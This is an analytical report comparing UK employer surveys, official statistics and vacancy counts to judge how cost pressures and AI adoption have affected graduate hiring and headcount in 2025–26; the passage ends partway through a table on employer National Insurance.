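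Deloitte has also pointed to successes, saying in its 2024 report that optimism was at levels that had come before good growth in 2010, 2014 and 2021. It did not say how often similar optimism had come before a disappointment, and by the last quarter of 2024 its survey was titled "CFOs double down on costs".

Deloitte added the graduate question in July, so the forecasts have no track record. If Deloitte repeats the question in July 2027, the answers about the previous 12 months will provide a first check on these forecasts, though from a somewhat different group of CFOs.

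### Deloitte's commercial interest

Deloitte makes money by advising companies on technology, including AI, and CFOs help decide whether to buy that advice. *Finance Workforce Strategy in the AI Era*, from Deloitte's US firm, describes for CFOs how AI is changing the staffing of finance departments. It appears on a website that lists "AI & Engineering" among the firm's services. The UK firm is legally separate, but it has also used the survey to offer its services. The survey's 2016 report ended by saying that Deloitte would be pleased to advise readers on how to apply the contents to their own circumstances.

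Deloitte sells AI projects, so a survey showing that finance chiefs are increasingly hopeful about AI is useful publicity. In both December and July, its announcement quoted the firm's UK chief executive welcoming the results on AI. Deloitte also put AI in the title of the July edition, when it could have led with cost reduction. The graduate result suits Deloitte too, since it would presumably prefer that budgets, rather than AI, were seen as holding back young people's careers.

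Against this, the survey has run since 2007, and its users would notice if Deloitte tampered with it. Rewording a long-running question to get a better headline would break a series that investors and central bankers use. Deloitte keeps past editions on its website and provides the historical data on request. Its full reports state under each chart what the percentages measure, so readers can compare the wording between editions. Financial data services such as Bloomberg also carry the figures. The Bank of England's work on the individual answers fed into a September 2019 speech by Michael Saunders, then a member of its rate-setting committee. The speech helped to lower market expectations of interest rates.

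That is a good defence of the regular questions on optimism, uncertainty and priorities, but a weaker one of the newer questions. The AI question has few earlier readings. The graduate question had no earlier wording to compare it with, and Deloitte alone decided which factors to include and to list cost control alongside AI. There is no sign that Deloitte altered any answers, and it published the unflattering net 47% for AI. Its interest is more likely to have affected which questions it asked and which answers it put first.

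## What other employer surveys say about AI and staff numbers

In Deloitte's October survey, 52% of CFOs expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year. According to The Straits Times, the survey ran from 17 September to 1 October 2026, and its 66 respondents included 12 from FTSE 100 companies and 25 from FTSE 250 companies. In most surveys that asked employers how AI had already affected staff numbers, fewer than one in ten businesses that used AI reported a cut.

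### Deloitte's October 2026 results

The 52% is a share of respondents, while July's 47% for AI and graduate hiring is a net figure, so comparing them doesn't show that CFOs became more pessimistic about jobs over the summer.

A third of the CFOs expected AI to help raise profit margins over the next year. If about 34 expected fewer staff and about 22 expected higher margins, at least 12 expected AI to reduce headcount but not to help raise margins in that time. This could be because companies often have to pay for redundancies and software before they save on wages, and a company whose competitors also use AI may have to pass its savings on to customers.

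Two-thirds of the CFOs (67%) said they had achieved just a quarter of the changes they ultimately expected from AI. If they were right, most of AI's effect on their companies was still to come, and that may include most of its effect on jobs. But the measure is loose, because each CFO chose their own end point, which could be a few more chatbots or a company reorganised around AI. "Changes" could also mean new products, quicker accounts or fewer staff.

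### Headcount and graduate hiring

A company's headcount depends on more than graduate hiring. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees loses 1,000 people a year and hires 1,000, including 200 graduates. If AI leads it to halve its graduate intake and nothing else changes, headcount falls by 1%. If it also hires 100 experienced engineers to run the new systems, headcount stays the same, and its CFO could truthfully say that AI had not changed the number of staff. If it instead replaces 500 call-centre workers with a chatbot and keeps hiring 200 graduates, headcount falls by 5%.

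Survey answers from growing companies are harder still to interpret. Suppose a firm with 500 staff wins enough new business to need 20 more people, but uses AI instead of hiring them. It may well report no change in staff numbers, although 20 people have missed out on a job. The Straits Times described something like this across the economy in October, saying that AI and high employment costs were encouraging firms to expand with fewer roles. People looking for a first job would feel the effect before existing employees did.

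The CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, surveyed more than 2,000 employers for its *Labour Market Outlook* in autumn 2025, and 17% expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next 12 months. Of those, 62% (about one in ten of all employers surveyed) thought clerical, junior managerial, professional or administrative roles were the most likely to be lost. Many graduates start in these roles, but so do many school leavers, and many experienced staff hold them too.

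*Human by Design* (2026), from BSI, the UK's national standards body, makes the point about recruitment more strongly. In the foreword, BSI writes that businesses appear to be using AI to "make cuts or freeze recruitment", and warns that companies which remove entry-level work will still need experienced people later. A recruitment freeze can close a graduate scheme without any redundancies. BSI sells training and certification in AI management, so it has some commercial interest in employers worrying about this.

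### Official figures for June 2026

Between 15 and 28 June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary fortnightly survey of private businesses of all sizes. In a July article, the ONS reported that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, up from about 12% in September 2023. Around half of businesses said AI had not affected their headcount. Medium-sized businesses were the most likely to report a reduction, at just under 7%.

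These percentages are easy to misread because ONS often writes "businesses" where it seems to mean businesses that use AI. For example, it reports that close to 60% of businesses use AI to improve their operations, but only about a third of all businesses use AI at all. The 7% is almost certainly a share of medium-sized AI users too, because the title of the headcount chart refers to "businesses adopting AI". If four in ten medium-sized businesses used AI, fewer than 3% of all medium-sized businesses would have cut staff because of it.

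The Next Web (2026), in an article on the same data, reported that 4% of AI-using businesses had reduced headcount. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reported that 29% of businesses of all sizes used AI in June. Multiplying the two figures gives just over 1% of businesses that used AI and had reduced headcount. The result would be similar, at 1.4%, if The Next Web's figure covered only businesses with ten or more staff.

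ITPro's *UK firms are automating roles* reports that only 1% of the smallest businesses and 1.2% of the largest increased headcount because of AI.

"Around half" reported no effect, and most of the rest were unsure or said that the question did not apply to them. ONS gives a fuller breakdown for businesses that used AI to improve their operations: 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase. These add up to only 70% because ONS left the "not sure" and "not applicable" answers off the chart but evidently kept them in the total when it calculated the percentages. Among the businesses that gave a definite answer, about 90% reported no change and 9% a decrease.

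That 9% is arguably the fairer figure, since a business that does not know how AI has affected its headcount may still have seen an effect. But it is far below 52%, and it covers the group most likely to have made cuts. The ONS found that businesses using AI to improve operations reported reductions more often than those using it for other purposes.

The ONS also asked which roles AI had affected. Among businesses that used machine learning to process data, 41% said it had affected administrative or clerical roles and 39% named data analysis roles, both common starting points for graduates. Only 12% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in this way, so the 41% amounts to about 5% of all businesses that size. A role can also be affected without being lost, for example if an analyst spends less time cleaning spreadsheets and more time interpreting them.

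### Small firms and the British Chambers of Commerce

A March 2026 study by the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) and the University of Essex seems even more reassuring. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that about 94% of the respondents were small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. Among the SMEs that used AI, 95% said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said job roles had not changed.

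Much of the gap between the BCC's 95% and the ONS's "around half" probably comes from how the two treat uncertain answers. Without those answers, the ONS figure for businesses using AI in their operations is 90%, five points below the BCC's. The BCC asked about one year, while the ONS asked about AI's effect so far, which gives businesses more time to have cut staff.

According to Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Half of SMEs Using AI*, about one firm in ten used bespoke AI, and these firms were more likely than others to expect a reduction in headcount. This may hint at what will come later, since adopting a bespoke system usually involves more than giving staff a chatbot. But firms that already want to cut staff may be more likely to commission such systems, so the finding does not prove that bespoke AI causes the expected cuts.

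A small firm's headcount may also stay the same because the work AI saves adds up to less than one full-time job. If AI saves a tenth of the work in a company of six people, the company can cut someone's hours, take on more customers or let everyone go home earlier. With the same saving in a department of 600, the company could do without 60 people. Large employers can turn small savings of time into fewer jobs much more easily, so the BCC's result is weak evidence about the companies in Deloitte's survey.

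### A survey that found new jobs

In October 2026, three in five respondents to a survey of UK businesses said AI had created jobs, according to *New report claims AI is helping create jobs in UK businesses* (Hale, 2026). Another one in five expected it to do so within two years, and one in ten took the opposite view.

This result appears to conflict with the roughly 1% of businesses that told ONS they had increased headcount because of AI, but the questions differ. A bank that hires five AI engineers and does not replace 50 departing clerks would answer yes if asked whether AI had created any jobs, even though its headcount had fallen. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that companies were recruiting people to work on AI, but weak evidence that AI had increased employment overall.

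Employers can gain AI skills without hiring. Among businesses with ten or more staff that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, the ONS found that around 62% were training or retraining existing employees. This is good for those employees but may leave fewer openings for graduates who learned to use the same tools at university.

### What counts as using AI

The share of businesses using AI ranges from 29% to 71% across these surveys. One of them, *Firm Data on AI* (2026) by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The table gives the UK figures.

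| Source | Who is counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| ONS, June 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | 29% |
| ONS, June 2026 | Businesses with 10 or more staff | 35% |
| ONS, June 2026 | Businesses with 250 or more staff | 49% |
| BCC and Essex, March 2026 | Mostly SMEs | 54% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, 2026 | Companies whose executives were surveyed | 71% |

Business size explains some of the range. The overall ONS figure is barely higher than the 28% for businesses with fewer than ten staff, because these make up most UK businesses. Timing explains a little more, since the overall ONS figure had risen from 25% in December. But neither explains why the BCC survey, dominated by SMEs, found more AI use than ONS found among the largest businesses. People who choose to answer a survey about AI at work may be more interested in AI than most, and the BCC's respondents may have counted tools that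 ONS respondents would have ignored.

The ONS suggests that the highest figure arises because executives take a broad view of whether their company uses any AI technology anywhere, while other surveys ask about specific uses. Employees often use AI even when their employer hasn't adopted it. In a separate ONS survey, 55% of workers said they used AI for work or education, much higher than the share of businesses reporting any use, although some of the workers' use was unrelated to their jobs.

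These definitions affect the headcount results too, because a broader definition of AI use makes AI's effect on jobs look smaller. Suppose that, of 100 companies, 35 use AI seriously and three of those have cut staff because of it. The share of AI users that have cut staff is then about 9%. If the survey also counts 36 companies where someone occasionally uses a chatbot to tidy up an email, there are 71 users and the share drops to 4%, although the actual job cuts are the same.

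Light use of AI was common in June. Only 10% of AI-using businesses with ten or more staff told ONS that they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The share was 9% among AI users with 250 or more staff, though large businesses were much more likely to be unsure. The average number of AI technologies used by each AI-using business had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 in nearly three years. Such modest use is unlikely to have led to widespread job cuts already.

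### Large companies and ordinary businesses

The CFOs in Deloitte's survey work for companies unlike most of those in the other surveys. For example, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade commissioned 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses for its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), then wrote up seven case studies: a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer, a design agency, an outdoor play charity, an event venue and an arts organisation. Few of these organisations are likely to run a graduate scheme.

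Even the top size group in the ONS survey is a poor match for Deloitte's respondents, because it includes both a builders' merchant with 260 staff and a supermarket chain with 100,000. The survey also leaves out finance and insurance, the public sector and several other industries. Banks and insurers recruit many graduates and have a lot of office work that AI could do, so the ONS figures may miss some of the employers where cuts are most likely.

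The ONS weights its survey to represent the number of businesses, so its overall figure might hardly move even if half of all companies with 250 or more employees cut staff because of AI next year. Those companies are a tiny fraction of British businesses but provide around two in five private-sector jobs. The figure for the largest size group would therefore be a much better check on Deloitte's forecast. In June, no size group reached 7%, including the largest.

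The respondents' job title alone does not explain why the surveys disagree, although finance chiefs spend much of their time looking for savings. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel also surveys mainly CFOs, at small and medium-sized companies as well as large ones. ONS reports that in the panel's January 2026 data, most firms said AI had not materially affected their number of employees over the past three years. Finance chiefs therefore do not always report AI job losses, though this finding covers only past effects.

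### Forecasts and outcomes

The table puts the main headcount results together, with the period each one covers.

| Source | Respondents | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times, on Deloitte | 66 CFOs of large companies | Next year | 52% expected AI to reduce headcount |
| CIPD, autumn 2025 | More than 2,000 employers | Next 12 months | 17% expected AI to reduce headcount |
| *Firm Data on AI* | Almost 6,000 executives, four countries | Next three years | Employment 0.7% lower on average |
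| *Firm Data on AI* | The same | Past three years | Over 80% reported no effect on employment |
| ONS, June 2026 | Medium-sized businesses using AI | So far | Just under 7% reported a reduction |
| IT Brief UK, on the BCC | SMEs using AI | Past year | 95% reported no effect |

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives about AI's past and expected effects on employment. More than four in five reported no effect over the past three years, but on average they expected AI to reduce employment over the next three. This difference between reported and expected effects appears even though the type of respondent and the definition of AI were the same for both questions. Employees surveyed for the same study instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

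Deloitte's forecast is compatible with the ONS results because the forecast covers the year to autumn 2027, while the ONS results cover the time up to June 2026. Most of the cuts that CFOs expected had not happened by then. For the forecast to come true, the share of large companies that have cut staff because of AI would have to rise from a few per cent to about half in little more than a year.

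There are some grounds for expecting job losses to rise sharply. AI use among businesses with 250 or more staff rose 13 percentage points in the year to June, and most CFOs in Deloitte's survey thought three-quarters of the change at their companies was still to come. Companies also tend to buy the software first and reorganise departments later, once they trust it. A survey taken between those two steps would find widespread AI use and hardly any job losses, much as the ONS did.

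Later ONS data allow a rough check of the CIPD's forecast. In autumn 2025, 17% of employers expected AI to reduce their headcount within 12 months. By the following June, with a few months of that period remaining, under 7% of AI-using businesses in any size group told ONS that it had done so, and the share of all businesses was lower still. The comparison is far from exact, because the CIPD surveyed different employers and included the public sector. Some ONS respondents who were unsure may also have made cuts. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that employers expected AI to reduce staff numbers sooner than it did.

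Deloitte's 52% covers cuts of any size. If half of companies cut staff and the rest stay the same, an average fall of 0.7% over three years means a fall of 1.4% at the companies making cuts. In the CIPD survey, about a quarter of the employers who foresaw a reduction expected to lose more than 10% of their workforce, but they made up only about 4% of all employers surveyed.

At the company with 10,000 employees, a fall of 1.4% over three years is 140 jobs, or about 47 a year. The company loses 1,000 people a year anyway, so it could make this cut without redundancies by leaving some posts empty. If all 47 came out of its 200 graduate places, the graduate intake would shrink by almost a quarter, while total headcount would fall by less than half a per cent.

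## What recruitment and vacancy counts show about graduate hiring

CFOs told Deloitte what had held back their graduate hiring, but not how many graduates they had hired. The two best-known counts of the graduate market differ. Large employers hired 8% fewer graduates in 2025, according to the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), and the market then stabilised in 2026. On the job site Adzuna, adverts for graduate jobs fell by almost half in the year to July 2026.

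### The 8% fall in 2025

ISE is a membership body for employers that recruit students and graduates. Its 290 employer members include Marks & Spencer, Rolls-Royce and Accenture, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026). Members tend to be larger employers with formal training programmes (Wonkhe, *Graduate jobs and recruitment reality*). For ISE's 2025 report, 155 employers gave details of their 2024/25 recruitment. They received more than 1.8 million applications and hired over 31,000 students, including 14,850 for graduate jobs.

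Lai and Hooley (2025) reported in *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* that graduate hiring had fallen by 8% in a year among the 99 employers that gave numbers for both years. They compared the total number of graduates hired in each year, whereas Deloitte's percentages count each CFO once. Their method is better for measuring how many places are open to graduates, but a few big recruiters can move the result. Without three large employers whose intakes had changed sharply, the fall was 4%.

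Although graduate hiring fell overall, only 42% of the 99 employers hired fewer graduates than the year before, while 25% hired the same number and 33% hired more. Subtracting the share that hired more from the share that hired fewer would give a net balance of only 9% reporting a cut.

Changes also varied widely between sectors. The table shows Lai and Hooley's figures for 2024/25 and what employers then forecast for 2025/26.

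| Sector | Change in 2024/25 | Forecast for 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and IT | -46% | -53% |
| Health and pharmaceuticals | -18% | -32% |
| Energy, engineering and industry | -16% | +1% |
| Finance and professional services | -8% | -8% |
| Built environment | -2% | +14% |
| Retail, consumer goods and tourism | 0% | -11% |
| Legal | +1% | -6% |
| Charity and public sector | +3% | -3% |
| All sectors | -8% | -7% |

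One or two companies could account for much of the collapse in digital and IT, because 99 employers across eight sectors is an average of only about 12 in each. The collapse would fit with AI replacing junior programmers, but law firms, which also give junior staff a lot of work that AI can help with, hired slightly more graduates.

The four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG, are in the finance and professional services sector, where the fall matched the overall average. *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some large professional services firms needed fewer graduates and other early-career recruits because of cost pressures and less routine entry-level work. Deloitte listed cost control and AI as separate factors in its CFO survey, but in its own industry the two seem to have combined to reduce hiring.

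Some employers replaced graduates with younger recruits. Hiring of school and college leavers, mostly as apprentices, rose by 8% in 2025. Tyler (2025), in *5 trends you need to know from ISE's Recruitment Survey 2025*, found that 33 of 55 employers that recruited both groups had shifted towards school leavers to some degree. On average, these 33 cut graduate hiring by 21% and raised school-leaver hiring by 12%. About one in five of the 55 had made a direct switch, hiring fewer graduates and more school leavers. School leavers' typical starting pay was at least £7,000 below the graduate median of £33,000, so a CFO might well attribute such a switch to cost control.

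### Stabilisation in 2026

Graduate jobs had stabilised by the next survey, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *Graduate jobs stabilise, but AI use disrupts recruitment* (2026), published on 14 October. The Institute again surveyed 155 employers, and reported that together they had more than 1.7 million applications and 31,577 hires and work placements in 2025/26.

Tech Times UK, drawing on a report in The Guardian, reported the change as a 4% rise in "early-career hiring" after an 8% decline the year before. The two figures may cover different groups. The 8% decline was in graduate hiring alone, while Tyler calculated that hiring of graduates and school leavers together had fallen by 5%. If the 4% rise refers to graduates alone, their hiring was still about 4% below its 2023/24 level. If it covers both groups, their combined hiring was about 1% below that level, and the figure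 for graduates alone could be higher or lower.

Either way, the result was better than employers had expected. In 2025, the 78 employers that gave Lai and Hooley a forecast expected to hire 7% fewer graduates in 2025/26. Three large employers accounted for the forecast fall, and the other 75 expected a 1% rise, which was closer to the result. Part of the error could come from a change in which employers answered the following year. Still, recruiters seem to have got the direction wrong even though they knew their own plans, which is a reason for caution about forecasts from CFOs, who are further from the hiring.

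ISE's members forecast a 7% rise in graduate hiring for the coming year. Employers are again split, with 45% planning a larger graduate intake, 40% a smaller one and 15% no change. Stephen Isherwood, ISE's joint chief executive, blamed the cuts on economic uncertainty, not AI.

ISE's members cut internships and placements while applications for university-level internships rose by 27%, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). Half of the interns in the 2025 survey had stayed on as graduate recruits, so fewer internships now could mean fewer graduates hired by that route in a year or two.

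Another count of large employers shows weaker hiring. High Fliers Research, which tracks leading graduate recruiters, found hiring at its lowest in 13 years, according to HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years*. Martin Birchall, High Fliers' managing director, described three years of reduced hiring. ISE's members reported a 4% rise in 2023/24, so the result depends partly on which large employers take part.

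### Applications per vacancy

ISE's employers received 141 applications for each graduate job in 2026, against 140 in 2025, 86 in 2022/23 and 38 in 2002/03. The figure would double if every student sent 50 applications instead of 25, even with the same number of jobs and students, so it doesn't mean that a graduate's chance of finding work is one in 141.

The ratio can therefore rise because of more applications, fewer jobs or both. In 2025, applications to employers with figures for both years rose by 4%, while graduate hiring fell by 8%. Together these changes would raise the ratio by about 13%, close to the 14% that Lai and Hooley found. The fall in hiring accounts for more of that increase than the rise in applications. In the previous two surveys, applications drove the increase, growing by 32% and then 15% while hiring also grew.

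Another explanation from Birchall is that graduates who fail to find a place apply again the next year, competing with new graduates, so a few poor years can leave a large backlog of applicants. The ratio would then stay high for a while even after hiring recovered, as it did in 2026.

### Adzuna's count of adverts

Adzuna gathers job adverts from across the web and classifies them. Its July 2026 figures appear in The Global Recruiter's *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report* (2026).

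| Type of vacancy | July 2026 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 8,383 | -45.6% |
| Entry-level | 192,864 | -8.1% |
| All | 791,490 | -9.6% |

The graduate figure was a record low, just below May's 8,398, and Adzuna's September count fell further to 7,826, 43% lower than a year earlier. The count had peaked at more than 55,000 in mid-2017. The long decline began more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI that can write and program cannot have started it.

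In July, graduate adverts fell almost five times as fast as vacancies overall, while entry-level adverts did slightly better than average. Employers that no longer needed junior staff would presumably have cut both. The cause therefore seems specific to graduate jobs, or to the adverts that Adzuna recognises as graduate jobs.

### Why adverts can halve when hiring does not

A count of job adverts can exaggerate a fall in graduate jobs or miss one completely, because a company can fill many places with one advert. If a bank hires 200 graduates through a single advert and 20 small firms advertise for one graduate each, there are 21 adverts for 220 jobs. If ten of the small firms then stop hiring, the number of adverts falls by 48% but the number of jobs falls by only 5%, and a survey of large employers would find no change. If instead the small firms carry on and the bank halves its intake,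 there are still 21 adverts but 45% fewer jobs. The problem is worst for graduate schemes, because 70% of the employers in ISE's 2025 survey recruited graduates in a single intake.

How long adverts stay online matters as well. Adzuna's 8,383 is a daily average and not the total number of graduate jobs advertised in July, as Wonkhe's *Are graduates facing the worst jobs market on record?* explains. The average depends on two things:

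adverts online on a typical day = new adverts per day × days each one stays up

If employers post 500 graduate adverts a day and leave each up for 30 days, about 15,000 will be live at any time. If they post just as many but take each down after 16 days, about 8,000 will be live. An employer that gets 140 applications for each job has good reason to close its adverts early.

Employers also fill some jobs without advertising them, and may hire former interns this way. In the Institute of Student Employers' *ISE response to Adzuna graduate vacancy figures* (2026), Isherwood suggested that some employers advertise less often because they already have so many applicants, or find candidates directly through sites such as LinkedIn. In the institute's *Have graduate jobs really nosedived*, Dan Doherty of the careers company Group GTI described employers trying to find suitable candidates before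 opening applications.

AI may have caused some of the fall in graduate adverts. In *Is this really the worst graduate labour market 'on record'?* (2026), Charlie Ball, head of labour market intelligence at Jisc, which provides digital and careers services to universities, argues that AI has made it easy to send large numbers of applications and that few recruiters think their old methods still work. If so, AI could have greatly reduced the number of adverts without doing any graduate's job. The explanation is plausible, but Ball did not measure how many adverts had disappeared for this reason.

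### What counts as a graduate job

The term "graduate job" has no standard definition. Adzuna uses an advert's title, description and other details to decide whether the employer wants graduates or requires a degree. If a company changes "graduate analyst" to "junior analyst" and drops the degree requirement, the advert may no longer be included in the graduate count, even if the same graduates apply and one is hired.

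Adzuna's other figures cannot rule this out. The graduate count fell by about 7,000 in the year to July 2026. Moving all of those adverts to Adzuna's entry-level category, which has about 200,000, would have added just over 3% to it, too little to stand out when the total is falling by 8%.

Judging by salaries, the labels "graduate" and "entry-level" seem to be a poor guide to the jobs. Adzuna's graduate adverts offered an average of £25,815 in July, compared with £38,162 for its entry-level adverts. The typical graduate recruit in ISE's 2025 survey started on £33,000. Large employers may leave salaries off their adverts more often than others, which would lower Adzuna's average. Even so, with a gap this large, Adzuna and ISE are unlikely to be counting the same sort of job.

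Adzuna's graduate category also seems to leave out much of the work that graduates do. In the 2023–24 tax year, the two largest industries for graduates a year after graduation were hospitals and primary education, followed by temporary agency work, according to official data cited by Wonkhe. Adzuna listed 16,389 hospital nursing jobs in July 2026, almost twice its whole graduate count, and 187,672 teaching jobs. The teaching figure looks too high to be a daily average like the others, since it would make up nearly a quarter of all vacancies in Britain, so it may include every advert placed during the month. Still, adding even a small fraction of those teaching jobs would raise the graduate total considerably.

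### Timing and the choice of employers

ISE's 2026 survey covers the 2025/26 recruitment year, and many of its members would have set their intakes for that year before the war with Iran. A small firm that advertised in July 2026 decided to do so after both the shock of the war and April's rise in the minimum wage. Hiring at large employers could therefore have risen slightly while adverts from smaller ones fell sharply.

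Comparing July with the previous July accounts for the usual summer lull in graduate recruitment, but not for employers moving their campaigns to a different month. September is a better test because many large schemes open in the autumn. Adzuna's September count fell 43%, which makes it less likely that the July figure was only an effect of summer timing.

ISE's survey is voluntary and misses most small employers. A company that closes its graduate scheme has little reason to stay in ISE or answer the survey, and if it drops out, the comparison between years won't include the places it cut. The survey also leaves out graduates who take ordinary jobs, and their prospects had worsened before 2026. The number of job adverts of all kinds fell by 13% between July 2024 and July 2025, according to the Recruitment and Employment Confederation.

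Over a longer period, the two counts moved in opposite directions. ISE's yearly changes add up to a rise of about 24% in graduate hiring over the ten years to 2024/25, while Adzuna's count fell by more than 70% between mid-2017 and July 2025. If companies that close their schemes drop out of ISE's survey, its total will be too high, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

### The "worst on record" claim

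The Daily Telegraph put Adzuna's July figures on its front page on 24 August, under a headline about the worst graduate jobs market on record. The headline is correct for Adzuna's data, which go back to 2016, but it needs much more support as a claim about graduates' prospects.

Ball argues that the claimed halving of graduate jobs in one year would be far worse than the fall in 1981, when unemployment reached 9.6%, and that Adzuna's figures would make July 2026 worse for graduates than the 2020 lockdown. Graduates make up half of the British workforce, so a collapse on that scale should also appear in other statistics, but it does not. Ball also doubts the starting point, because 2017 was the best year for graduate jobs in Adzuna's data but not actually the best of the decade.

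Ball's further argument, that Adzuna covers only a small part of the market, is weaker because it compares the adverts online on an average day with the jobs filled in a whole year. Ball estimates that the site's 15,397 vacancies in July 2025 were between 5% and 10% of all the jobs graduates got that year, which implies a total of roughly 150,000 to 300,000. If each advert stayed up for a month and July was a typical month, Adzuna would have listed about 185,000 graduate jobs over the year, which is within that range. Adzuna's sample may be unrepresentative, as Ball says, but it isn't necessarily small. ISE's sample is certainly small, since its members hired 14,850 graduates in 2024/25, which is also between 5% and 10% of Ball's total.

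Ball estimates that the graduate market in September 2026 was subdued and much the same as a year earlier. ISE's results support this. Jisc works for universities and ISE for graduate recruiters, so both have reasons to discourage panic about graduate jobs, but neither presented the market as healthy. Isherwood called the 45% fall in Adzuna's figures "clearly concerning". Together, the two counts suggest that graduate hiring at large employers fell moderately in 2025 and roughly held steady in 2026, while graduate jobs became much harder to find through online adverts. The trend at small firms is less certain.

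### Graduate and youth unemployment

Official data show a slow decline in the share of graduates in work. The Higher Education Statistics Agency surveys people about 15 months after they finish their course. Of those who left university in 2023–24, 81% were in work, compared with 82% and 83% of the two previous year groups, according to Times Higher Education's *Drop in graduate employment ‘a cooling, not a collapse’* (2026).

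Some of the other 19% had gone on to further study, which *What do graduates do?* (Greaves, 2026) counts alongside employment as a successful outcome for the same year group. The survey also counts a graduate who works in a café as employed, so a shortage of graduate-level jobs could push people into worse work without lowering the figure much. Most of the latest group would have answered by about late 2025, too early to reflect anything that happened in 2026.

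Youth unemployment figures are more recent and look much worse. Unemployment reached 16.2% among people aged 16 to 24 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with around 5% among all adults. The rate leaves out anyone who is neither working nor looking for work. If 60 out of 100 young people are studying and not looking for a job, 34 are working and 6 are looking, the unemployment rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%, although only 6% of the whole group are unemployed.

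Most people in this age range are not graduates. The figure includes school leavers, who compete for jobs in shops and restaurants, and students looking for evening work. It can rise when cafés stop hiring, even if graduate schemes are full. The same weak market affects new graduates, especially those who need a temporary job while they apply for something better, but the 16.2% does not measure how many of them are out of work.

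### Checking the CFOs' answers

ISE's 2026 survey is the closest thing to a check on what CFOs said about the past year, because it covers large employers, counts actual hires and refers to roughly the same 12 months. A small rise in hiring does not contradict the net 62% of CFOs who said cost control had reduced their graduate intake, since companies might have hired more without cost control.

ISE's survey is evidence against reading the 62% as the share of companies that cut their graduate intakes. Even in 2024/25, when total hiring fell by 8%, only 42% of ISE's employers hired fewer graduates. If the same share of Deloitte's companies had cut their intakes, at least a fifth of its CFOs would have said that cost control reduced graduate hiring even though their company's intake had stayed level or grown. The comparison is rough because ISE's members include law firms, charities and public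 bodies, and the year is different. But 2025/26 seems to have been a better year for hiring, so the true share of such CFOs may have been larger.

Adzuna's comparison of July 2025 with July 2026 covers almost exactly the same 12 months as the CFOs' answers, but it does not separate large companies from others and counts only advertised jobs. The official employment figures for graduates end too early, and those for young people include too many who never went to university. None of these counts can show whether cost control reduced hiring more than AI did, because they record how many people employers hired or advertised for but not the reasons.

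The CFOs' forecasts for the year to July 2027 cannot yet be checked, and early signs conflict. In September, when many employers were starting to recruit for 2027, Adzuna's count was down 43%, but ISE's members expected to hire 7% more people. ISE published its last two surveys in October. If it keeps to that timetable, its count of people hired in 2026/27 will appear in October 2027.

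## How cost cuts, outsourcing and AI can shrink a graduate intake

When a board tells its CFO to save money, next year's graduate intake is among the easiest costs to cut because the company has not hired those graduates yet. Employees with two years' service are entitled to redundancy pay, and managers usually argue for keeping people they already know.

Across the whole economy, downturns also tend to reduce employment most among young people. Employment fell much further among people aged 16 to 24 than among older adults after the recession of the early 1990s, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, according to *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute. NEET stands for "not in education, employment or training".

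### Why savings targets fall on graduates

Trainees usually cost more than they bring in at first. Suppose a graduate costs £46,000 a year in pay, tax and training, and does work worth £30,000 in the first year, £45,000 in the second and £60,000 in the third. The company is down £16,000 after one year, £17,000 after two and £3,000 after three, so it gets its money back only in the fourth. If the graduate leaves after two years, the company never recovers the £17,000.

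Cancelling the place cuts this year's budget by the full £46,000. The work the graduate would have done doesn't appear in the budget, and the profit the company gives up is more than three years away, by which time it may have a different CFO.

Uncertainty can make it sensible to postpone an intake even when a company expects hiring now to be profitable. Suppose the company expects to gain £20,000 from each graduate if the economy does well and lose £15,000 if it does badly, and thinks the two equally likely. Hiring now is worth £2,500 per graduate on average. If the company waits a year, it can see how the economy is doing and hire only if it is doing well. Even if the delay cuts the gain by £4,000, to £16,000, waiting is worth £8,000 per graduate on average, which is more than hiring now.

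British companies had reasons to delay hiring in the spring of 2026. In March, 57% of firms rated the uncertainty facing their business as high or very high, up 10 percentage points from February, according to the Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026). But they still expected employment to grow by 0.1% over the next year, the same as before. That forecast is an average of three months' answers, so a sudden hiring freeze would have taken time to show up in it. It also covers all staff, not just graduates.

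### Employer National Insurance

Employer National Insurance is a tax that employers pay on wages above a threshold. In April 2025 the government raised the rate from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the threshold from £9,100 a year to £5,000. The new rate and threshold still apply, according to the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*.

A salary of £32,000 is typical for a new graduate at a private company. It was the median for the September 2025 intake at the private-sector employers surveyed by Heffernan (2026), in *Graduate labour market remains buoyant, although degree apprentices enjoy greater pay growth*, though the whole sample had only 46 employers. The yearly tax on that salary used to be:

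(£32,000 − £9,100) × 13.8% = £3,160

It is now:

(£32,000 − £5,000) × 15% = £4,050

The increase is £890, or about 2.5% of what the company previously paid in salary and National Insurance together. For anyone earning more than £9,100, it is £506 plus 1.2% of salary. Because the £506 is fixed, the increase is proportionately larger for low earners, which is why the Resolution Foundation (2025), a think tank, called the change "bottom-heavy" and warned of a risk to low earners' jobs.

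| Yearly salary | Tax before April 2025 | Tax now | Increase as a share of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
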